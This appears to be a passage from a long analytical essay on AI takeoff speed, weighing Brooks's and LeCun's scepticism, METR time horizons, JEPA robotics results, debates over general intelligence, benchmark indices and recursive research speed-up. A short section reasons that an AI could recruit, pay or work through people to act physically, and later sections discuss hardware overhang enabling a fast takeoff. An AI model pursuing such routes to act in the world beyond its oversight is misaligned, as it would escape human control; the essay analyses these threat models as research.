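Deployment takes decades, even for software. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, and the free Unix-like system Linux appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt Linux until 2012. Hardware takes longer. In 1987 Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the traffic in San Francisco. *Deployment at scale takes decades*, a 2025 essay, describes a result from his own work that took thirty years to start becoming practical.

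Changing the whole economy takes even longer. By Brooks's count, electrification, air travel and container shipping each needed more than fifty years of large-scale use to do it. If LLMs followed the same pattern from 2023, they would reshape the economy in the 2070s.

Brooks's examples are real, but he chose them, and they may not be representative. LLMs have already spread faster than Linux did. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release, because they already had the phones and computers to run them on. Brooks could reply that asking a chatbot for a recipe requires much less change than rebuilding a company around one, and he would probably be right.

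His figure for research is easier to challenge. Ten to twenty years is how long people have taken to develop ideas, and Bostrom and Good ask what would happen if machines did that work. The human pace rules out a fast takeoff only if machine researchers would be about as slow. That is the point in dispute, so Brooks needs a further reason to believe it.

### A researcher without hands

MIRI's reply to the Edge discussion didn't name Brooks, but a footnote bears on his argument. Lanier had suggested that in a dangerous machine the AI would matter little compared with the actuators, the parts that act on the world. MIRI compared this to saying that people rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. The comparison is partly right. Chimpanzees have hands quite like ours and have built no cities, so hands can't explain the difference, but people couldn't have built cities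 without hands.

However, an AI can get people to do physical work for it. It can write to them, pay them or work for a company that employs them. If its job is to improve AI, it mainly needs computers. A laboratory could have such a machine without selling it to anyone or replacing a single factory controller, and the machine would hardly depend on progress in humanoid robots.

MIRI addressed Brooks soon afterwards in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which praised him for dispelling myths about the state of the art but complained that people in such debates were expressing their feelings about the word "AI" instead of examining Bostrom's claims. The same complaint applies to much of what Brooks has written since. He usually argues against people who expect robots in every home within a few years, and one can agree with him completely about those robots while still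 expecting a fast takeoff in software.

He could reply in two ways. The first is that once a research machine had used up any hardware overhang, it would need new chips and power stations, and such equipment changes slowly, as B-52s and factory relays do.

Brooks's argument about competence also applies to AI research. A person who writes excellent code in an AI laboratory usually also has some idea which experiments are worth running, when a result looks too good, and when to abandon a project. Brooks would warn against assuming that an LLM that writes equally good code has the same judgment, because it may not. Testing this would mean giving the LLM an unsolved research problem and letting it choose the experiments.

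## LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun's view of LLMs is a reason to expect them to fail such a test. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that developers have to train an LLM for every situation it may face. A system that had seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid when somebody asks one of the endless questions it wasn't trained for. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still thinks LLMs are a dead end.

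LeCun's criticisms apply only to pure LLMs, by which he means models that produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and take each token back in before producing the next. He argues that their errors build up, that text holds too little information about the world, and that these models can't plan. Even if he is right on every count, people could still build superintelligence some other way, and he expects that they eventually will.

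### Errors that build up

LeCun made the first argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, in an interview that the software company Lokad reviews on its blog. Suppose that each token has a probability e of being a mistake that spoils the answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still right is then:

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001, or one mistake in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right. At 10,000 tokens, the length of a long report, the chance is about 0.005%.

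The algebra is correct, but it assumes that each token is equally likely to be wrong, whatever came before, and that the LLM can never recover from a mistake. One wrong digit does spoil a recitation of pi, but an LLM that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. If it repairs 99% of its mistakes, the error rate e falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 per token, and the chance of getting 10,000 tokens right rises from 0.005% to about 90%.

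The reviewer at Lokad agrees with LeCun that LLMs are not enough for AGI, but doubts that a single token can be wrong. If an LLM is asked whether Laplace was a great mathematician and told to answer like an opinionated Frenchman, it might begin "No, absolutely not", which looks like a mistake until the sentence continues "he was the greatest of his time!" The reviewer also points out that people can't talk indefinitely without error either, and that an LLM can stop or admit that it doesn't know.

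LeCun's formula is therefore a fair description of a system that never checks its output. How well it describes current systems depends on how often they detect their own errors, which researchers can test.

### METR's time horizons

The best test so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff measure how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI systems. They fit a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The system's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A horizon of two hours means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system may need only a few minutes.

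If LeCun's formula held for minutes of human work instead of tokens, each horizon h would imply a constant rate f of fatal mistakes per minute, where (1 − f)^h = ½. The last column below gives that rate, calculated from METR's horizons rather than measured directly.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Implied fatal mistakes per minute of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
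| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 0.10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 0.07% or less |

The implied error rate fell by a factor of roughly 250 in three years. So even if LeCun is right about how errors accumulate, he can't treat e as a fixed property of LLMs. His formula takes the error rate as given, so it can't predict how far developers will be able to reduce it.

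METR calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Two months later it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the older figures in the table are slightly too high. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

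METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those measurements can't establish whether the trend has continued. The choice of tasks also favours LLMs. LeCun's assumption that errors go uncorrected is less plausible for software, which an LLM can test, than for a historian's argument or a business plan.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. With a constant rate of fatal mistakes, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on five-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. LeCun's formula still helps explain why a system can do impressive work and yet be too unreliable to work unsupervised.

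### What a child sees

LeCun's second argument compares an LLM with a small child. A large LLM might train on 20 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is 60 terabytes, and a person reading for eight hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received:

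16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

By this measure, the child has seen nearly twice as much data as the LLM has read. LeCun concludes that machines will not reach human-level intelligence from text alone and need to learn from something as rich as vision.

One objection is that most of what a child sees is repetitive. A nursery wall looks much the same from one second to the next, while each line of a text contains something new. LeCun regards the repetition as an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns to predict. He is right that a system would learn nothing from a signal without any regularity, but it would not learn a thousand times as much from a thousand hours of the same wall as from one hour.

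Bytes are a poor measure of information. Zheng and Meister put a person's overall throughput at 10 bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours comes to 72 megabytes, about a millionth of the LLM's text. The rate probably understates what a child learns, since it measures the speed of behaviour, but whether the child or the LLM receives more information depends on where one measures.

Lokad's reviewer argues that if intelligence needed that much visual data, people born blind should be at some disadvantage, yet those the reviewer had met seemed cleverer than average. A few acquaintances are weak evidence, and blind children still learn about objects by touching them, hearing them and bumping into them. The example counts against a special role for vision, but much less against LeCun's broader view that a mind has to learn from the physical world. The reviewer also argues that animals inherit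 much of what LeCun wants machines to learn. A foal can walk within hours of birth, before it has collected much data of any kind.

LeCun's own research raises another problem for the data argument. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, describes a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video. That is over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the network came nowhere near a four-year-old's grasp of the world. LeCun could fairly answer that the video was low in resolution, the network was small, and children learn by acting as well as watching. But that would mean the quantity of visual data is not the main thing LLMs lack.

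### Planning without words

LeCun's third argument is the most important because it shows what he would build instead. A person in an unfamiliar situation can imagine several actions, predict their results and choose the best. LeCun told Manyika that a pure LLM produces one token after another, without first searching through possible outcomes and comparing them.

LeCun concedes that many current systems are no longer pure LLMs. Some produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, much as AlphaGo evaluated possible moves. He calls this "a very primitive form" of search. He wants systems to search among abstract descriptions of the world instead, because he thinks people plan that way. Someone working out how to get a sofa through a door imagines turning it, without composing sentences about it.

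His plan for such a machine appeared in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. At its centre is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. In a version that learns from video and actions, it works like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present scene into a list of numbers. These might capture where a cup is and how fast it is moving, but not the exact pattern of light on it.
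2. An encoder does the same for the scene a moment later.
3. A predictor takes the first list, together with an action, and predicts the second list.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the prediction closer to the real second list.

Most systems that generate video have to fill in every pixel, including unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a windy tree. A JEPA can leave those details out. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

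If the encoder gave the same list of numbers for every scene, the predictor would always be right but would have learnt nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. Assran and colleagues prevented it partly by using a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the targets.

Once the predictor works, a machine can use it to plan. A person gives it a picture of the goal, and the machine encodes the picture. It then tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and looks for the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

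best actions = those that minimise |predicted result − goal|

The machine performs the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. It does not need separate training for each task, which is what LeCun means when he says a world model lets a machine deal with new situations.

Long plans are much harder, because a robot with ten possible actions at every step would have 10²⁰ possible plans of 20 steps. LeCun therefore wants several layers of JEPAs, with higher layers making vaguer predictions about the more distant future. In his example, a traveller going from Paris to New York first decides to get to the airport, then decides to find a taxi, and only much later decides which muscles to move. This is close to Russell's problem of inventing abstract actions, and LeCun admits that nobody has a general way to make machines learn such layers.

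Lokad's reviewer replies that language already supplies the units for planning. "Taxi" is a good unit because airports put up signs with that word on them, and a planner that ignored the word would get lost. This is a good defence of LLMs for plans that people have already divided into named steps, but it doesn't help much with tasks such as finding keys in a pocket.

### The robots

Assran and colleagues tested the idea on robot arms. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter encoder on internet video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of unlabelled video of a robot arm, including failed attempts. The team then ran the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training video. For each action, the planner tried 800 possibilities, kept the most promising, generated more like them, and repeated this ten times.

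For comparison, the team used Octo, a system that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure is an average over ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, though with only 20 trials, luck could have affected them a lot. The system also had considerable help from people. For picking and placing, they did some of the planning by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

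The same paper supports LeCun's claim that machines should not plan by predicting pixels. The planner took four minutes to choose each action with Cosmos, a model that generates video, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though it tried ten times as many possibilities with V-JEPA 2. Every attempt to pick up and place an object with Cosmos failed. But V-JEPA 2's makers ran the comparison, and they believed nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before, so a team that specialised in Cosmos might have got better results.

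LeCun goes too far if he means that predicting pixels doesn't work at all. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a world model that generates up to a minute of detailed video, and the company says the scenes stay consistent in three dimensions. The video is impressive, but it isn't yet evidence that a robot could use the model to decide what to do.

LeCun's alternative, JEPA, also suffers from compounding error, the fault he finds in LLMs. Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2's predictions become less accurate as it predicts further ahead, because each prediction starts from the last one. A robot controlled by V-JEPA 2 limits this error by taking a new observation after every action, much as an LLM can run its code and read the result. If new evidence can correct a JEPA's mistakes, it can also correct an LLM's, at least where such evidence is available.

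Meta's researchers continued the work after LeCun left. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much data as V-JEPA 2 had. They also trained some of the predictors to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, which reduced the build-up of error. Given only a picture of the final goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. The last figure is much lower than V-JEPA 2's, but V-JEPA 2 was also given intermediate pictures.

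Zholus and colleagues also tested robots that follow written instructions. The best picked up and placed objects 53% of the time but never managed the lifting task, possibly because the word "lift" was rare in the training data. The comparison is loose, since the systems had different training and received their goals in different forms.

LeCun says that making present systems bigger will not be enough, but *RoboJEPA* reports that his own architecture improves quite predictably with size. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² calculations, and then models of several sizes began to succeed. Zholus and colleagues think their models have learned nearly all they can from their recordings, and that further progress needs more varied data. Brooks predicted much the same difficulty for robot hands.

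An outside group has found better evidence that machines can learn to act partly by watching. In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller on a later version of Meta's encoder. It succeeded in 45% of trials on two real tasks that require two arms. When they first trained its predictor on videos with written descriptions but no record of the robot's movements, success rose to 80%. In a simulated test, this video training helped far more than extra training on the original demonstrations. However, the videos showed robots, so the result doesn't measure how much a robot would learn from watching people.

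### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue this research at AMI Labs. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that investors put $1.03 billion into the company, valuing it at $3.5 billion before the investment. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it had no product or research results of its own at the time. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors not to expect a product in the usual three months, because the company was starting with fundamental research.

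In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a model that connects images with language. It understood pictures about as well as the best slightly larger models and needed nearly three times fewer operations to produce its text. LeMagIT found the efficiency more notable than the performance.

The most substantial result since then is a theorem about LeJEPA, a newer version of the architecture. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes the proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero. They proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the real quantities behind its input, such as an object's position and speed, rather than learning a shortcut. A plan made with the learnt model is then as good as one made with the true state of the world.

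The conditions are demanding, because the hidden quantities have to follow a bell curve and the data have to cover the possible situations evenly. Klindt and his co-authors tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. When the data covered all the arm's positions evenly, the network recovered the joint angles with a score of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The score never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from a program that moved the arm towards goals.

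People also mostly move towards goals, and so do the robots in demonstration videos, so the easiest data to collect may be the kind that the theorem doesn't cover. LeCun likes to describe babies who throw every toy off a high chair to see whether it falls, and a machine might need to explore similarly. A second paper from his group, published the same month, found that current world models are brittle.

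AMI Labs is therefore a serious research project with few results so far. It is too early to hold that against LeCun, who helped to develop neural networks for decades before most of his field adopted them. But his criticism of LLMs would be stronger if his alternative could already do something useful that they can't.

### Brooks on world models

Brooks agrees with LeCun that LLMs have serious limits, but he expects them to become useful parts of larger systems, while LeCun wants a different system at the centre. In his scorecard of January 2026, Brooks writes that an LLM gives "something that sounds like an answer", which may or may not be accurate. He once asked ChatGPT how to adapt some software to a new Apple chip, and it recommended functions that didn't exist. He thinks the remedy is to box LLMs in with software that checks and restricts what they do, and he sees real progress of this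 kind in coding assistants.

Brooks calls the hopes for world models "probably reasonable" but complains that everyone defines the term to suit themselves. LeBrun had a similar worry and predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. Brooks is especially scornful of training AI agents on video games to learn a world model. He thinks it would be easier to read the code, since the programmers have already written the game's geometry and physics. His objection somewhat misses the point, because researchers may use games to develop methods for the real world, which has no code to read. It also doesn't apply to V-JEPA 2, which learnt from real video.

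Brooks has a better objection to the way companies train robots. He distinguishes between a *situated* machine, which responds to its surroundings, and an *embodied* one, which also has to deal with weight, force and contact. He thinks most training neglects these physical demands and treats robots as "just apps with legs and arms". V-JEPA 2 is open to this criticism because it plans from camera images and the position of its gripper, without data on how hard the gripper is squeezing.

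Other researchers have tried adding touch. In *Touch-JEPA* (2026), a planner that had learnt from touch as well as vision grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 test scenes. A planner using Meta's vision-only encoder succeeded in 27 of the same 50. In one scene, the vision-only planner squeezed harder than the test allowed and still didn't lift the object high enough. This supports Brooks's view that touch is important, but the better planner was also a JEPA, the kind of model LeCun proposed. Brooks's and LeCun's ideas may work better together than alone.

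### A delay, and what might follow it

If LeCun is right about LLMs, superintelligence will require a better design. LLMs could still help researchers find one sooner, because testing a new design involves a great deal of mathematics and software, the two fields that LeCun exempts from his criticism.

The delay could also make the eventual takeoff faster. If LLMs stopped improving and a better design then appeared, it could use the data centres built for LLMs, which would be a hardware overhang in Bostrom's sense. The largest training run in *RoboJEPA* used fewer than 10²³ calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵, more than 200 times as many.

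There are currently too few robot recordings to make good use of that much computing power on a system like *RoboJEPA*. LeCun is trying to build a system that could learn mainly from ordinary video, which is more plentiful.

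## Whether intelligence is one general ability

LeCun has another objection to the idea of a leap, which would apply to any machine, not only LLMs. He thinks that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. This matters for the speed of a takeoff because Bostrom's takeoff equation represents intelligence as a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be ordered from less to more.

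### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences, gives the best-known picture of such an order. His scale of intelligence starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues far beyond Einstein. He argues that we imagine the scale running only from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal only with other people. He places Einstein and the village idiot close together because they have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few small genetic differences, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

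Bostrom borrowed the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein. Brundage reports that Bostrom thinks the gap between them is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a machine that improved at a steady rate would spend years below the village idiot's level and then overtake every human in a short time.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about minds the size of planets. But the two men may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky measures distance "in the space of brain designs", while on a scale of discoveries in physics, Einstein is far from both the village idiot and the chimpanzee, who are at zero. The argument about speed depends on how long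 engineers would need to get from one point to the next, which neither scale measures.

*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains fast and slow takeoffs with an invented intelligence scale that puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200. A machine that gained 10 points a year would take three years to get from chimpanzee to village idiot and another fourteen to reach Einstein. The numbers are only illustrative, but they happen to support Hofstadter's view.

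Machines have crossed the human range on some tasks, but the time they took varies too much for a single line to show how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are. In chess, it took about thirty years. Mac Hack entered human tournaments in 1967 and played like a modest club player, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. On the American bar exam, it took one new model. OpenAI estimated that GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom tenth of candidates and that the next model, GPT-4, scored near the top tenth.

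The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thinks "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules. He concludes that there is "no one place to improve it" and that one project is therefore unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. LLMs are some evidence against this view, because training one network to predict text improved its translation, programming and chemistry together.

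Even a correct scale of intelligence would not show how much power a higher position brings. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's guides, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who notes that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. He also questions why a superintelligence should be as far above us as we are above mice, when it might be as far above us as Einstein was above everyone else.

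### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun told a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun argued that people seem general only to themselves. He said we are bad at chess, for example, because we lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. He also told Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat you at it. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he replaced the term "AGI" with "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI.

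Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he thinks brains and large AI models are roughly Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. In that sense a brain could learn anything computable. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

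LeCun answered with a counting argument about vision:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals, or about 10^301,030.
2. A task such as "Is this a cat?" gives a yes or no for every signal. There are therefore 2^(10^301,030) possible tasks.
3. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe the whole brain, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains.
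4. Human brains can therefore perform almost none of the possible tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks follow no pattern. A typical one would require answering yes to one picture and no to the same picture with a single fibre changed. LeCun says something similar to Manyika, that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random. The counting argument also applies to every machine anyone could build. A computer with a billion times as many bits as a brain could still perform almost none of the tasks, so the count doesn't show whether it would be better than a person at the ones that matter.

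Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite fault. A home computer from 1980 could also run any program given unlimited memory and time, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. His remark about inventing chess and the 747 is better evidence, because people invented both with limited memory and time.

The two men were closer on the state of the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis said at Davos the next month that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

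### What LeCun would put in place of AGI

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, only good compared with other people. They propose that researchers stop aiming for AGI and pursue *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead, meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because a checklist of skills would never end.

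The paper relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if every possible problem is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. Suppose a learner sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next digit. If all sequences are equally likely, 0 and 1 are each right half the time. Guessing 0 is better only in a world where patterns tend to continue. A learner therefore has to make assumptions about its world, and those assumptions will fail in some other world.

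But the world has patterns, and people and machines face the same ones. The theorems allow a machine to learn every useful task better than a person does, as long as it does worse on tasks that nobody faces.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the more practical argument that resources a system uses for one task are not available for others, and that training a network on several tasks sometimes makes it worse at each. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its makers designed it for that problem. They conclude that the AI we use for protein folding should not also be the one that folds our laundry.

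AlphaZero only partly supports them. It used one learning method to beat the best specialist programs at chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. Using a general method to train specialist players is close to what the paper recommends.

None of this shows that machines can't exceed people in every domain. A fully general intelligence would have to be good at every possible task, but a superintelligence only has to be better than people at the tasks people care about, which by LeCun's own count are a tiny share of the total. If human abilities are a narrow set that evolution happened to favour, they may even be easier to surpass. LeCun doesn't dispute that machines could exceed people, since he expects them to match us in every domain. The goal he and his co-authors propose is also very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, except that their system has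 to be able to learn the skills, while Bostrom's has to have them already.

They could reply that a collection of specialists is not one superior mind. Bostrom would probably agree, because he refused to count a corporation as a single intellect. But a company could train a thousand copies of one good learner, each for a different job, and use another program to send each request to the right copy. People would then have lost their advantage at all thousand jobs, even if the system did not count as one mind.

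Specialisation is a better objection to the speed of a takeoff, because each new skill might need its own data and training. The strength of this objection depends on how far learning one skill helps with learning the next, which is partly a question of fact.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single score. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, makes it possible to compare old and new models even though they have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%.

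The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one number for its capability, C, much like a chess rating. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In the standard version of such a formula, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

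On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 130 should score 12%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results. If one model took an easy test and a hard one, and a newer model took only the hard one and scored higher on it, the method can estimate the score the newer model would have got on the easy one.

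The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167, which puts it well ahead of GPT-5 but doesn't mean it is 11% more intelligent.

The index does not prove that machine intelligence is one thing, because the method assumes a single number and would produce one for any set of scores. The case for a single ability depends on how well that number predicts the individual results. If it predicts them well, models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming and writing.

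Even this would not show that one ability causes the others. Children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more computing power, data and staff behind them, and their makers try to improve everything that customers and benchmarks test. Scores could rise together for these reasons even if the skills were otherwise unrelated. A better test would be to improve a model at only one skill and see whether its other skills changed. Epoch AI has also noticed a second pattern in the scores, on which Anthropic's models stand out, and named it "Claudiness".

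The index also depends on the choice of tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it draws on coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and "agentic" tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software. None of these tasks requires a body. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field, so AlphaFold would do badly.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that any single score for general intelligence depends on how someone divides mental work into types and weights each type; equally reasonable weights could give a very different score. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks but prone on others to errors that few people would make. On their view, Brooks is right that a good exam result doesn't prove wider competence, but a silly mistake doesn't rule it out.

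### Puzzles that are easy for people

François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which LeCun and his co-authors also want to measure. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and loses marks for taking many more moves than people do.

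The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, checked that people could solve them. Its reports *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026) give the results for the games:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best reasoning models | Under 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
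| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The last two scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A *harness* is the software that shows the model the game, records what happens and passes on the model's moves. ARC Prize uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies. The other harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model has available during a long task. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparison and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

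Both scores are informative. People are allowed a notebook, so it seems fair to give a model a good way to keep notes, as long as nobody designed it for these particular games. But the 37-point gap means that much of what we call a model's ability depends on the software around it, so comparing one company's 99.9% with another's 30.2% would be a mistake if the harnesses differed.

In March, these results seemed to count against Yudkowsky's line. Models that could write professional software scored under 1% on games that ordinary people can finish, so they had no sensible place between the chimpanzee and Einstein. Six months later the best score had risen more than a hundredfold, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that developers must train an LLM for every situation it may face. The games used for scoring were not public, but developers knew what kind to expect and could train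 their models on similar ones. The scores alone therefore can't show how much of the gain came from a better general ability to learn.

### Paper and cats

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, LeCun's colleague at New York University, argued in an exchange with him that most problems can be solved on paper. LeCun objected that no robot is as capable as a cat.

LeCun had been using the cat as an example for years. *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes him in February 2024 saying that a house cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each. That makes 1.6 trillion connections, roughly the number of adjustable values in the largest LLMs at the time. He concluded that the machines' size could not explain why they were less capable. The comparison is loose because a connection in a brain is not really equivalent to a number in a network, but robots in 2026 still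 can't chase a mouse through a cluttered shed.

Wilson and LeCun could both be right, because they are counting different tasks. Suppose a machine is 20% better than a person at work on paper but only a tenth as good at physical work, and that paper tasks make up a share w of the total. Its overall score, where a person scores 1, is:

1.2w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 1.1w

The machine overtakes people when w is more than about 82%. A mathematician might set w at 95% and call the machine superhuman, while a nurse might set it at 50% and score the machine at 0.65, far below human level, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

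LLMs can do algebra and cats can't, so neither the comparison nor the algebra shows which ranks higher on Yudkowsky's line. But Wilson's tasks matter more for the speed of a takeoff, because AI research is mostly mathematics and software.

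## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Sceptics and enthusiasts now largely agree that AI is speeding up AI research, which it could do long before a machine could tidy a kitchen. But faster research would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, even though the next one is usually harder to find.

### A condition that researchers can measure

Economists express the condition with a number, r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good gets twice as much research done. Suppose also that each doubling of all the research ever done doubles the quality of the software r times. Then:

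1. To double the quality, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI systems do research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the rest would in theory fit into the next two and a half years, though Ord's minimum generation time would rule out infinitely many. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so with the same first year there would be only three doublings in ten years. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. The exponent p in the worked example on Bostrom's equation is 1/r − 1, so growth is explosive when r is above 1.

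Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded from their own model that ideas in AI are getting harder to find, and that each unit of AI progress now takes more resources than the last. That doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI researchers could improve faster than the problems get harder. This happens when r is 2, even though each doubling then needs 41% more research than the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each improvement takes more work.

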